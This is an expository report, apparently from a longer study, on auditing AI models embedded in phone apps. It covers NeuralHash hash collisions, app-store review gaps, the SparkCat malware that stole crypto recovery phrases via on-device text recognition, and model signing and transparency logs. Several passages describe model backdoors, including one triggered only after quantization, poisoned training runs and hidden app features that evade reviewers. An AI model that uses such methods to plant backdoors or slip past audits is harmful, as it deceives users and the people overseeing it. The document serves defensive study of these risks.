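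On August 18, 2021, a developer using the name AsuharietYgvar published what they described as a working version of Apple's NeuralHash, taken from software already on people's phones. The Register's *Apple didn't engage with the infosec world on CSAM scanning* (2021) reported that the model seemed to have been there since at least December 14, 2020, nearly eight months before Apple announced the system. This shows that a company can put a model on many phones for months without the public noticing, although the model's presence doesn't mean that Apple was already scanning photos.

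Another developer took only hours to produce the first false match, two clearly different images with the same hash, according to Vice's *Apple defends its anti-child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions*. Apple replied that the developers had examined a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, and that it had designed the system to handle false matches. A second, secret algorithm on its servers would recheck any account that passed the threshold, and then people would look at the photos.

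Experts disagreed about how much the false match mattered. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have the same weakness. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, thought the worst anyone could do was waste the time of Apple's reviewers. Both could be right, since Green was talking about the model and Weaver about the whole system.

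The developers had made that false match on purpose. The next day, Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, looked for accidental ones. In Roboflow's *NeuralHash collisions* (2021), he describes running the published model on 1.43 million ImageNet pictures. He found 595 pairs with the same hash, not counting exact duplicates. Most were altered versions of the same picture, which NeuralHash is supposed to match. Only two pairs showed different things: a nail and a ski, and a hatchet and a worm.

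Apple had reported three false matches when it compared 100 million ordinary photos with its list. Dwyer thought his own result was probably in the same range. He put the rate at two in two trillion pairs, but his total counted every pair twice. The number of distinct pairs among $n$ pictures is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \approx \frac{(1.43 \times 10^6)^2}{2} \approx 1.02 \times 10^{12},$$

so the rate was about two in a trillion.

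That may or may not agree with Apple's figure, depending on the length of Apple's list, which Dwyer couldn't find. If the list had 15,000 hashes, Apple's test would have involved 1.5 trillion comparisons, and Dwyer's rate would predict three false matches, the number Apple reported. If the list had a million hashes, the rate would predict about 200. Dwyer's rate is also imprecise because it is based on only two accidental matches.

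Even at the higher rate, accidental matches would not have led to many false accusations. Someone with a million photos would have about two false matches on average, far below the threshold of 30, though this is twice the rate Apple had conservatively assumed when it set that threshold. The threshold offers less protection against deliberate false matches, since a person who can make one can probably make 30. The system relied on the secret algorithm and the human reviewers to catch those, and outsiders could test neither.

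Researchers also couldn't check the list of image hashes, because the phone would hold it only in encrypted form and the original images are illegal to possess. The list was arguably the most important part, because NeuralHash will match any picture whose hash is on it, whether the picture shows abuse or a political protest. Apple planned to include only hashes supplied independently by child-safety organizations in at least two countries. It also promised to publish a fingerprint of each version of the list and to let auditors confirm, on Apple's premises, that it had combined the organizations' lists correctly. Dwyer still considered the process opaque and open to abuse. Researchers have since shown that an image matcher can itself have a hidden second purpose, so even a correct list wouldn't rule out misuse.

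Outsiders learned more about NeuralHash in two days than West and colleagues could learn about the purpose of Instagram's model in two years, partly because Apple had made specific claims, including an error rate, that anyone with the model could check against their own results. Neither Instagram nor TikTok had published an accuracy figure.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 after widespread criticism and abandoned it in December 2022, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) recounts. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy, later said the main reasons were that scanning could have given data thieves new openings and could have led to bulk surveillance, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), a summary by an association of privacy professionals. Neither reason concerned how often NeuralHash made mistakes, so the developers'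 tests probably contributed to the criticism without deciding the outcome.

Two victims of child sexual abuse sued Apple in 2024, accusing it of failing to stop images of them from circulating on iCloud. Their complaint cited the abandoned NeuralHash plan, according to *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A US judge dismissed the case in July 2026. She ruled that federal law did not require Apple to look for such material and said that it was up to lawmakers to protect children, as BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports.

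## What does app-store review check, and what has passed it?

Apple and Google review an app before most people can install it. They can question the developer, reject the app or remove it later, and a developer who wants to reach phone users has little choice but to cooperate. West and colleagues had none of these powers when they studied TikTok and Instagram, so the stores should be much better placed to find hidden behavior in an embedded model, if they look for it.

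### What the stores check

According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app in the App Store, and Apple also scans each one for malware and other software that could affect safety, security or privacy. The developer must give reviewers full access, including a working login or a full-featured demonstration mode if the app has user accounts, and must keep its servers running during the review. The developer must also explain any feature that isn't obvious.

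This works well for features a reviewer can see. A reviewer can open the camera, try a face filter and check that it does what the description promised. But if a model also scored the same picture for something else, the reviewer wouldn't know unless the app displayed the scores or the developer mentioned them. The guidelines don't describe Apple testing models or examining their weights. Apple may do more than it publishes, since it has reason not to tell malware authors what its scans look for.

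Google also reviews apps submitted to Google Play and keeps checking them after installation. Its Android scanner, Play Protect, examines each app at installation and scans the device periodically. Google says that if Play Protect finds a potentially harmful app, it may warn the user, disable the app or remove it automatically.

Google Play's *Malware* policy covers any code that might endanger users, their phones or their information. A model that mistakes toddlers for teenagers contains no malicious code, and the app around it may contain only ordinary code for loading the model and reading its results. A malware scan would therefore be unlikely to flag either.

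In some markets, Apple lets developers distribute iPhone apps outside its App Store. Those apps go through a narrower review called notarization, which still applies Apple's rules on hidden features, downloaded code and personal data.

### Rules that could cover a model

The broadest of these rules covers hidden features. In the February 2026 version of its guidelines, Apple told developers not to include "any hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and said that an app's functions should be clear to both users and reviewers. Developers had to describe each new feature in their notes for the reviewer, and Apple warned that it would reject generic descriptions.

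On a plain reading, the rule covers undisclosed uses of a model. If an iPhone app scored people's photos for 512 concepts without telling anyone, the scoring would be hard to call documented. The developer might reply that the scoring was only part of a feature users knew about, such as caption suggestions. Apple's wording leaves unclear how much of a feature's inner workings a developer must describe.

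Apple has revised the guidelines twice since February. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the June version with the previous one sentence by sentence and found no changes affecting the clauses on hidden features, downloaded code or third-party AI. On October 16, Apple added guideline 2.5.19. According to *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026), an article on the Japanese phone news site すまほん!!, the guideline again bans hidden, dormant and undocumented features. It also makes obfuscating an app's code to hide such a feature grounds for removing the app and closing the developer's account.

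Reviewers may find that last part difficult to apply. Many developers, including those of TikTok and Instagram, scramble parts of their code, often just to deter copying. Reviewers have to decide whether a developer is protecting a known feature or hiding an unknown one, and if the model is encrypted, they can't tell from the file itself.

The rules on downloaded code fit models less well. Apple bans iPhone apps from downloading code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy bans apps from downloading executable code from anywhere except Google Play, and lists three types of program file as examples. Neither company mentions model files. A new model can change what an app does as much as new code can, but a developer can reasonably treat the model as data, because it consists mostly of numbers and the runtime that does the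 arithmetic is already in the app.

Google's ban on executable downloads could therefore apply to a model in one file format but not in another. Some frameworks convert a model into compiled program code, which the ban seems to cover, but it doesn't seem to cover the same weights in an ordinary model file. Google also forbids an app to "modify, replace, or update itself" except through Google Play. A strict reader might apply that rule to models too, though none of Google's examples of violations involves one.

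Apple's rule for Mac apps fits models much better. An app from the Mac App Store may not download code "or resources to add functionality or significantly change the app" from what reviewers saw, and a model is surely a resource. If Apple applied the same wording to iPhone apps, a developer could still correct a model's mistakes between reviews but would have trouble justifying a new set of outputs.

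Only one of these clauses mentions AI. It requires developers to disclose where an app will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get the user's explicit permission first. PPC Land's *apple tightens app store age controls and data sharing disclosure* dates the change to November 13, 2025.

Apple's reviewers enforce this clause. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains of repeated rejections despite making improvements. The reviewer tried the app on an iPad and said it appeared to send personal data to an outside AI service without clearly explaining what it sent, naming the recipient and asking permission. The developer replied that the feature was a paid addition to a module that ran mostly on the device.

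If that developer had replaced the outside service with a local model, the app would have stopped sharing the data with a third party, so the clause would no longer have applied. This gives developers a good reason to keep data on the phone, but users may also hear less about an AI feature once it becomes local.

Some of Apple's other privacy rules could still apply. Developers need permission both to use personal data and to send it anywhere. They may not secretly build a profile of a user from collected data, or use data from facial-mapping tools for advertising. An iPhone app that used a local model to estimate ages from faces and then chose advertisements by age would probably break the advertising rule, even if every step happened on the phone. The ban on secret profiles is less certain to apply, because a developer could argue that scores that never leave the phone are not collected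 data.

### No duty to declare a model

None of Apple's guidelines requires a developer to declare that an app contains a model, submit the model separately for testing or explain how it works. The October revision didn't change this. *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) lists all seven changes, which concern matters such as promotional images, payment links and intimate imagery. Google's policy on downloaded code has no such requirement either.

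The store receives a model inside the app as part of the package. But without an explanation, a reviewer would have as much trouble finding the model and working out its purpose as the researchers who surveyed embedded models had, and would usually have more apps waiting.

Apple does require explanations in a few cases. An app that claims to measure health must disclose the data and methods behind its accuracy claims, and Apple will reject the app if Apple can't validate them. An app that blocks spam calls must explain its criteria for identifying spam. Both rules could cover an app that uses a model for these tasks, but only because of what the app does. A developer could put an equally error-prone model in a photo app without having to explain it.

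Google has a procedure that it could adapt for models. Developers must declare to Google any foreground service used by their apps for recent versions of Android. A foreground service is a task, such as music playback, that continues while the user does something else. The developer describes the task and its effect on users and supplies a demonstration video. A similar declaration for models could cover what each model takes in, what it returns, when it runs and where the results go.

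A dishonest developer could lie on such a form. It would be most useful with companies like Meta and TikTok, which are unlikely to risk their place in the stores over a false declaration. It would also give researchers something specific to check, as Apple's published error rate did with NeuralHash. Even honest developers might struggle to complete it if they buy finished AI packages. Apple already holds developers responsible for the third-party components in their apps, so it could tell them to ask their suppliers.

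### The model can change after approval

An app can get a different model after passing review. Apple's guidelines allow apps to download additional resources. If an app needs them to work on first launch, the developer must tell users the size of the download and ask before starting it. The developer doesn't have to tell users what the download contains, although the general rule on hidden features still applies.

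The reviewer may well have seen the first version of such a model, since the app has to work during review, but later versions are a problem. Suppose an app gets a list of concept scores from its model, sorts them and keeps the ten highest. That code would work with 512 scores or 1,500, so the developer could add a thousand concepts, including sensitive ones, by replacing the model file without changing the code the reviewer saw.

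Apple requires developers to describe new functions in their notes to the reviewer, but those notes accompany a submission. A developer that changes only a model on its own server submits nothing to Apple. The hidden-features rule would still forbid a secret new use, but Apple's reviewers would have no routine occasion to look for one.

An app's model can change without the developer's involvement, as when Google replaces one of ML Kit's shared models or an operating-system update replaces a system model. The developer may not know until users complain. One company controls each of these models for a very large number of apps, so one careful test of each new version would be useful to all those apps.

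A store has more control when it delivers the models itself. Google receives every version of a model sent through its delivery service for on-device AI, and could in principle compare each version with the last. It doesn't receive models that come from a developer's own server. A digital signature could prove who issued those models, but not that a store had reviewed them.

Even without updates, the reviewer may have a different model from the user, because some apps choose a model to suit the phone. A reviewer with an English-language phone could test an app thoroughly and never receive the model that the app downloads in Korea.

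### What a privacy label can leave out

Both stores display privacy labels, in which developers briefly summarize the data their apps collect. The labels center on data that leaves the device, so the developer of an app that analyzes photos on the phone and sends no data off it may have nothing to declare. If Instagram's ten scores never left the phone, its labels could be accurate without mentioning them.

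Google makes a similar distinction in its rules against abusive apps. One category in its *Mobile Unwanted Software (MUwS)* is an app that "collects and transmits" sensitive personal data without adequate notice or consent. An app that only examines the data locally doesn't fit that description, however sensitive the results.

There are good reasons for privacy labels to leave out data that is processed only on the phone. A keyboard has to process every word its user types, and a camera app has to process every face in front of it. If the labels listed all local processing, they would be long and nearly the same for every app, and people would be less likely to notice which apps send their photos to advertisers. Data on a company's server is also more exposed to theft, sale and legal demands than data on one person's phone.

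But this distinction works badly for models that infer new facts. Finding the edge of a face for a filter and estimating the person's age are both local processing, but few users would regard them as the same. Some participants in West and colleagues' interviews said local processing made no difference to their attitude. They would be missing information about what the app had inferred about them.

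The label also depends on what the app does with the results. If an app analyzes a photo locally and then sends the developer a list of scores, the label should reflect that, even though the photo itself stays on the device. To check this, a store would need to recognize that a few numbers in the app's traffic describe a user's photo. The developer could also start sending the scores long after writing the label.

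Apple's guidelines require more detail in the app's privacy policy, which must identify what data the app collects, how it collects it and "all uses of that data". Here too, it is arguable whether an app has collected data that it only examined on the phone.

### SparkCat

In February 2025, the cybersecurity company Kaspersky reported that apps in both stores contained malware, which it called SparkCat. The malware used on-device text recognition to find and steal screenshots of recovery phrases from people's photo galleries. A recovery phrase is a series of words that restores access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who has the phrase can take the money, and the owner can't change it as they would a password.

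The first infected app Kaspersky found was ComeCome, a food delivery app for the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia that was in both the App Store and Google Play. When a user opened its customer support chat, the app asked for access to their photos. Kaspersky's *SparkCat trojan stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play* points out that this request looked natural because customers often send pictures to support staff. Once the user agreed, the malware read the text in every photo it could access and uploaded the photos whose text matched rules from the attackers' server.

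SparkCat read text using ML Kit, a Google toolkit that thousands of honest developers also use, so the attackers didn't need to train a model or tamper with one. It downloaded a text-recognition model for Latin, Korean, Chinese or Japanese script, depending on the phone's language setting.

Kaspersky found ten infected apps on Google Play and eleven in the App Store. People had downloaded the Google Play apps more than 242,000 times. The malware could steal a phrase only from someone who had granted access to their photos and had the phrase in one of them, so the download count doesn't measure the number of victims. Kaspersky gives no total for the losses.

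Some of the apps were clearly made to lure victims, such as a set of similar messaging apps from one developer that advertised AI features. Others seemed to come from real businesses. Kaspersky could not tell whether their developers had added the malicious code deliberately or had unknowingly included an infected component.

The campaign had been running since at least March 2024, so it had escaped both stores' checks for most of a year. In Security MEA's *New Crypto-Stealing Trojan Targeting Users in AppStore and Google Play*, Dmitry Kalinin, a malware analyst at Kaspersky, attributed this to the malware's lack of visible symptoms and its reasonable-looking permission requests. Kaspersky believed this was the first malware of its kind to get into the App Store. The company sells security software for phones, so it benefits from showing that store review is not enough. But the infected apps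 were gone from both stores by the time it published its findings.

On April 2, 2026, Kaspersky (2026) announced a new variant of SparkCat in two App Store apps and one Google Play app. The apps were business messaging apps and another food delivery app. The Android version searched for Japanese, Korean and Chinese words, which suggested that its targets were mainly in Asia. The iPhone version searched for English recovery phrases, so it could affect people almost anywhere. Kaspersky thought the same developers were responsible and reported that the apps no longer contained the malicious code.

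If an auditor had tested SparkCat's text-recognition model on a million pictures, the results would have correctly shown that it read text well and had no backdoor or undisclosed outputs. The auditor could also have confirmed that the model was Google's own. People would still have lost their savings, because the harm came from ordinary app code that chose the photos, searched for recovery phrases and uploaded what it found.

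Existing store rules were enough to ban SparkCat because they already prohibited hidden features and sending personal data to third parties without permission. A form for declaring models would not have stopped it, because the attacker would have declared a text reader for the support chat. To catch it, a reviewer had to notice that the app read far more photos than a support chat could need, or that it sent them somewhere unexpected.

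On-device AI did help the thieves by letting them upload only the pictures that seemed valuable. Without it, they would have had to upload whole galleries and search them on their own servers, so far more data would have left each phone. Local models are good for privacy because most of the data can stay on the phone, but that also makes this kind of theft less conspicuous.

### Apps that changed after review

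Other apps have passed review and later turned out to have features that the stores prohibit. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified dozens of "nudify" apps in the App Store. These apps use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. A follow-up in April found that the store's search suggestions and advertisements were steering people toward such apps (Mendes, 2026, *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*).

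WIRED later uncovered a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains. Many of the apps claimed to offer ordinary services, such as language lessons or workout coaching, but gave some users a hidden page for making explicit deepfakes. According to passages quoted in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026), the network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens in a week. The hidden features came from the web and did not depend on a model on the phone, but they show that users can receive something very different from what a reviewer approved. A model that can be replaced after review carries the same risk.

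Apple introduced guideline 2.5.19 in response to this kind of deception. Rijo (2026) observes in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that the guideline mostly restates existing rules more clearly, since Apple acknowledged that hidden features were already banned. Tsai, a Mac developer who writes about Apple's platforms, is more critical, arguing that App Review can't prevent apps from changing after approval and can only punish developers afterwards.

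Rijo quotes Apple's statement that in the previous year it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety problems from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. In the case described in the forum complaint about third-party AI, reviewers also caught a subtler problem in an app whose developer seems to have meant no harm.

The totals don't show what share of bad apps the reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many they miss. If 500 unsafe apps had slipped through, Apple would have stopped 99.7% of all unsafe apps. If 50,000 had, it would have stopped 75%. The totals also don't show whether any of the blocked apps had a problem with an on-device model. Reviewers could be very good at stopping payment scams and still have no way to notice an undisclosed set of photo labels.

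Stricter enforcement also harms honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran App Review, says he deliberately kept the guidelines vague so reviewers could judge new kinds of app and dishonest developers couldn't argue their way around the wording. Tsai quotes him arguing that this works only if reviewers tell developers what they did wrong. Shoemaker describes the developer of an AI photo app who lost their account after a notice that identified no app, version, date or screenshot. He says App Review has been closing accounts itself since about the middle of 2026, whereas a separate fraud team made that decision in his time.

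Developers of AI apps would be especially exposed to vague enforcement of a rule against undocumented features, because a model bought from a supplier may have outputs that the developer never uses and doesn't know about. If a reviewer found these outputs, the developer would need to know which model caused the concern before they could explain the outputs, remove the model or ask the supplier for a different version.

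## What does a signature on a model prove?

An app's model can change after a store has approved the app. A digital signature lets the app or an auditor check that a model file came from a particular issuer and hasn't changed since it was signed. The signature doesn't show what the model does, but checking it takes little work, and free software for it already exists.

### Hashes and keys

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the file is a short list of labels or a 2.6-gigabyte language model. The same file always has the same hash, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Different files can in principle share a hash, but nobody has published a practical way to find two that do. Trial and error would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, or around ten trillion years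 at a billion billion attempts a second.

A hash posted beside a file offers little protection on its own, because whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too. A signature prevents this by using a private key, which the issuer keeps secret, and a public key, which the issuer publishes. *Sentry* (2025) explains that signing software usually hashes the file first and then signs only the short hash.

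RSA, an older signature method, shows how the two keys work together. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The issuer raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16.$$

The signature is 16, and anyone can check it using only the public numbers:

$$16^3 \bmod 33 = 4.$$

If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the calculation still gives 4, and the check fails. They would need the private key to make a signature that fits the new hash. In this small example they could work out the key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, but real keys have hundreds of digits.

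### Signing a whole model

A model often consists of several files. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a common format for signing them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists each of the model's files with its hash and includes a single signature over the whole list. To check a model, a program verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the listed hashes.

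Imagine a photo app whose model has three files, with these invented and shortened hashes:

| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | d204 |
| Labels | 51b8 | 51b8 |
| Settings | e93f | e93f |

If someone changes one of the weights from 72 to 73, a single bit flips and the model probably behaves almost exactly as before. But the hash of the weights file no longer matches the one in the signed list, so the check fails. If the attacker also updates the hash in the list, the check of the list's signature fails instead.

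The attacker could also sign the altered list with their own key. That signature would be valid, so the checker has to know whose signature to accept. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac points out that several accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offer versions of Meta's Llama, but only one belongs to Meta. Others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name isn't enough.

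The software that checks the signature must also work correctly. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, an early version of OpenSSF's command-line tool could report that a model had passed when the check had failed, which version 1.0.1 fixed. Version 1.1.1 came out in October 2025 and still used version 1.0 of the signature format. Maruseac said in July 2026 that version 1.2 would be released soon.

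NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, has worked with OpenSSF to sign models as people upload them. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) names IBM and the AI company Cohere as further adopters.

### A valid signature on a bad model

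A model's signature will pass every check even if the publisher, or an employee acting without the publisher's knowledge, planted a backdoor before the model was signed. Nesbitt (2026) similarly notes in *Signing is for the bad days* that a hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but not whether it was ever the right file.

In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of image-recognition software made by Ultralytics. The first batch went through the project's normal publishing system and carried valid attestations, which are signed statements about a file. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that a later batch, uploaded with a stolen password-like token, had none. The attestations didn't protect people who downloaded the first batch, but they helped investigators work out how the attackers had published each batch.

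*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training to limit an insider's opportunity to alter it before publication. Early signing wouldn't help against sabotage during training. Maruseac mentions interns who had compromised other interns' training runs.

Still, a signature helps an auditor who finds a backdoor, because the publisher can't simply say that someone else altered the file after release. The publisher would have to admit that it issued the file or explain how someone else used its key.

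### Models inside the app and models that arrive later

Android and iOS require developers to sign apps, and the signature covers any model inside the app package. Someone who changed the model and redistributed the app would have to sign the package again with a different key, and Android wouldn't accept the result as an update to the original app.

A signature doesn't guarantee that two users have the same model. Google Play can deliver different packages of one app to different phones, each with a valid signature. To find out whether two phones have the same model, an auditor should compare the hashes of the model files themselves.

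An app's signature doesn't directly cover a model that the app downloads later. An encrypted connection protects the file on its way to the phone, but it doesn't help if someone has already replaced the file on the developer's server, so either the app or the service that delivers the model has to check the file.

An app can verify its model in two ways. If the app contains the model's expected hash, it accepts only that exact file. The app's own signature covers the hash, so it indirectly protects the model too. To change the model, the developer has to release a new version of the app. If the app instead contains a public key, it accepts any model the developer signs, including one with a thousand new outputs. Both methods stop outsiders from replacing the model, but only the hash stops the developer from replacing it between app reviews. Developers have a reason to prefer the public key,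 since it lets them update the model without releasing a new version of the app.

Servers have a similar gap. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes systems that can check packaged software before it starts, but then let it download an unchecked model. According to the paper, NVIDIA and others sign their models, but checking those signatures at download is still a manual step.

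Delay is a weak reason to leave out the check, because an app can hash a model while downloading it. In Kliukovkin's tests, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing the model afterwards added up to 53%. Phones have slower processors than servers, but they usually have slower connections too, so hashing should rarely slow the download.

If an app checks the signature only at download, someone could also alter the file before the app uses it. CoSAI recommends checking again just before loading the model into memory. On a phone, that second check could cause a noticeable delay every time the app loads a large language model.

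### The conversion problem

A public model rarely reaches a phone in the form its publisher signed. A developer may convert it to another file format, quantize it, or retrain part of it for a new task. Any of these changes the hash, so the original signature no longer matches. CoSAI says that whoever changes a model should sign the new version, but that signature shows only who issued the converted file and doesn't prove that the file is a faithful copy of the original.

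An outsider could check this by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face in August 2026, all in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion. In up to 148 cases, the original weights and any other data used in the conversion were available, but the publisher hadn't recorded the software environment, which the GGUF format has no field for.

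The environment matters because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to calculate $1.23 \times 1.23 + 0.0024$. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.51, and adding 0.0024 still gives 1.51 after rounding. If it does both steps before rounding, it gets 1.5153, which rounds to 1.52. Both methods are legitimate, and which one a program uses can depend on the processor and on how the program was compiled. During quantization, this difference can slightly change the step size the program chooses for a group of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores.

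These differences are usually harmless. When Liu and Tsai quantized a model with 1.5 billion weights both ways, they found no significant difference in how well the two versions predicted text. But the files had different hashes, so an auditor comparing hashes couldn't have told an honest conversion from a malicious one.

Liu and Tsai also showed that the problem is largely fixable. They tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four of the collections. Using only what the publisher had disclosed, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor once they had supplied the right rounding setting and the precision the publisher had used for each part of the model. A publisher could easily record both details.

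Publishers also need to share their calibration data, the measurements the quantizer uses to identify the weights that matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one set from the same text and got slightly different values. Quantizing with those values changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

Phone apps often use other formats, and conversions to those formats may be easier or harder to repeat. Outsiders also can't repeat a conversion if the developer keeps the original weights secret. In that case, the developer could run the conversion in a trusted execution environment that signs a record of which program ran on which inputs.

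OpenSSF plans to let version 2 of its format include signed statements that one model is a quantized version of another. Such a statement would at least identify who vouched for the conversion. But even reproducing the conversion exactly wouldn't expose a backdoor designed to activate only after quantization, because the conversion would have been done correctly.

### Transparency logs

A company could sign one model for most people and a different one for a few. Both signatures would be valid, and no user could detect the difference on their own. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list of signatures that anyone can add to but nobody should be able to delete from.

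Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF recommends, keeps such a log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that the checking software can confirm that a model's signature is in the log, while publishers can watch for signatures they didn't make. Logs of this kind typically hash their entries in pairs, then hash those hashes in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log, so a phone can confirm that an entry is included without downloading every entry. For a log with about a million entries, it needs only 20 hashes, since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$.

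If an app refused to load any model that wasn't in the public log, its developer couldn't give one person a special model without recording it there. If the log showed only one model for a release, and every phone enforced the check, everyone on that release would have the same file.

But apps with several legitimate variants would be harder to monitor. If the log listed twelve models for one release, eleven might be for phones with different chips and one might be sent only to a journalist. The log wouldn't show who had received which model, or what any of them did. It would give auditors a list of files to ask for, which they don't have now. Somebody would also have to watch the log and check that its operator showed everyone the same entries.

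Publishers who sign with their own keys or certificates can bypass Sigstore's log. NVIDIA, for example, instructs users to check its models against a company certificate.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. The AI version can also list the model's training data and the earlier model it came from, according to a developer posting as ralphbean in *OMS model signature and other attestations*.

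A bill of materials would save auditors a lot of work. Huang, Hu and Chen had to compare layers and weights to find out which public models app developers had adapted. With such a list, an auditor who found a fault in a public model could look up the apps that use models adapted from it and test those first. The auditor could do the same if a training dataset turned out to contain illegal or sabotaged images.

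The accuracy of a model's ingredient list depends on the person who wrote it. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif notes that the two main formats describe a model's history without cryptographic proof. A developer can sign the list, but this proves only who made the claims. If the developer left out a dataset, the signature would still be valid. The list also doesn't show when an app runs the model or what the app does with the results.

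Anchore's *Open source AI models* says that most software bills of materials leave out AI models. Anchore sells software for making these lists, so it has an interest in reporting the gap, but in early 2026 OpenSSF also described connecting model signing to AI bills of materials as future work.

### Signing in consumer apps

OpenSSF and CoSAI name model catalogs and business suppliers as adopters, but no phone apps. In July 2026 Maruseac was still asking for help adding signature checks to model-sharing sites, AI frameworks and tools such as Ollama, which downloads language models to users' computers. If the common frameworks checked signatures automatically, many app developers would get the protection without building it themselves.

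Some consumer software does check its models. Chrome, for instance, downloads its model in a signed package, and other apps may have private checks. But a private check mainly protects the developer against tampering. An auditor can use it only if the developer also publishes the hashes or signatures of the models it has released.

With that information, an auditor could determine whether a phone has the version that somebody checked, which is one of the four audit questions. CoSAI's approach would also let an independent auditor sign a statement of test results tied to the model's hash. Anyone could then check whether the results applied to the file on their phone. If this had existed for Instagram, a changed hash would have shown immediately that the published results were out of date.

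Signatures wouldn't answer the other three questions. A developer can leave a model out of any published list, so signatures can't establish that an auditor has found every model in an app. They also don't show what a model computes or where its outputs go.

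## What can be seen from outside while a model runs?

A signature can identify a model file, but it can't show when or how often an app runs the model. To learn that, an auditor has to watch the device. When West and colleagues attached monitoring software to TikTok and Instagram, both apps seemed to run fewer functions. An auditor can also watch an app's effects on the rest of the device from outside the app. The app is less likely to react to this, but the auditor sees much less.

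| What an auditor can watch | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Files | When a model arrived and how big it is | Whether the model has processed anyone's data |
| Memory | Roughly how much of a model is loaded | What the model is for |
| Power | Which processor is busy, and for how long | What data it is working on |
| System logs | Names of models, services and features | Anything the software's makers chose not to log |
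| Network traffic | When data leaves the device, how much, and where it goes | Encrypted contents, or anything that stays on the device |
| Outputs | How a model responds to chosen inputs | Results that the app never displays |

Most of these signals work better for large models than for small ones. A language model takes up gigabytes of storage and keeps a processor busy for seconds at a time. A vision model of a megabyte or two would go unnoticed in the hundreds of megabytes of memory a photo app may use anyway.

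### Chrome's four-gigabyte file

On April 23, 2026, the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff created a new Chrome profile for a program that checks the privacy practices of 100 websites. The program loaded each page, waited five minutes and moved on, with no keyboard or mouse input. Six days later, Hanff found four gigabytes of AI model files in the profile, including the weights of Gemini Nano, a Google language model that Android also uses. He described his investigation in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, published by That Privacy Guy.

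Hanff's computer was a Mac, and macOS logs the files that programs create, change and delete. He used this log to reconstruct what happened on the afternoon of April 24:

- At 16:38:54, Chrome created a folder for on-device models.
- At 16:47:22, it began unpacking the model in a temporary folder, at the same time as a security update and some browser data.
- At 16:53:22, it moved the weights to their permanent folder. It also registered four smaller models, which Hanff says check text for safety and route prompts.

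The whole process took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. The three times come from separate pages of the log, so they may show when macOS saved each page rather than exactly when each event happened. An error of a few minutes wouldn't affect the main finding.

Hanff compared the log with three other records on the same computer. Chrome's saved data for the profile gave the same model version as the folder name in the macOS log. The saved data also contained a rating of the computer's hardware, which Chrome uses to decide whether a device should get the model. A list of features active in the profile included one for downloading models in the background. The log of Google's update program showed that a seven-megabyte control file had arrived on April 20, three days before the profile existed.

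Of the four records that Hanff presents as agreeing, only the macOS log came from software that Google doesn't make. The control file is also weaker evidence than the others because it shows only preparation for a download. Still, Google had no reason to invent records of its own download. Together, the records establish that Chrome put the model in a profile where nobody had used an AI feature.

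Chrome had recorded one attempt to validate the model, and Hanff concludes that Chrome ran it. If it did, it was probably checking that the model worked on that computer. The entry doesn't show that the model read a web page or anything else in the profile.

Hanff also argues that the download began before a user could have refused it, because one switch at Google controlled both the download and the settings page for on-device AI. A shared switch suggests that Google turned both on together, not that the download came first. But a user who didn't know about the download would have had no reason to look for the settings page.

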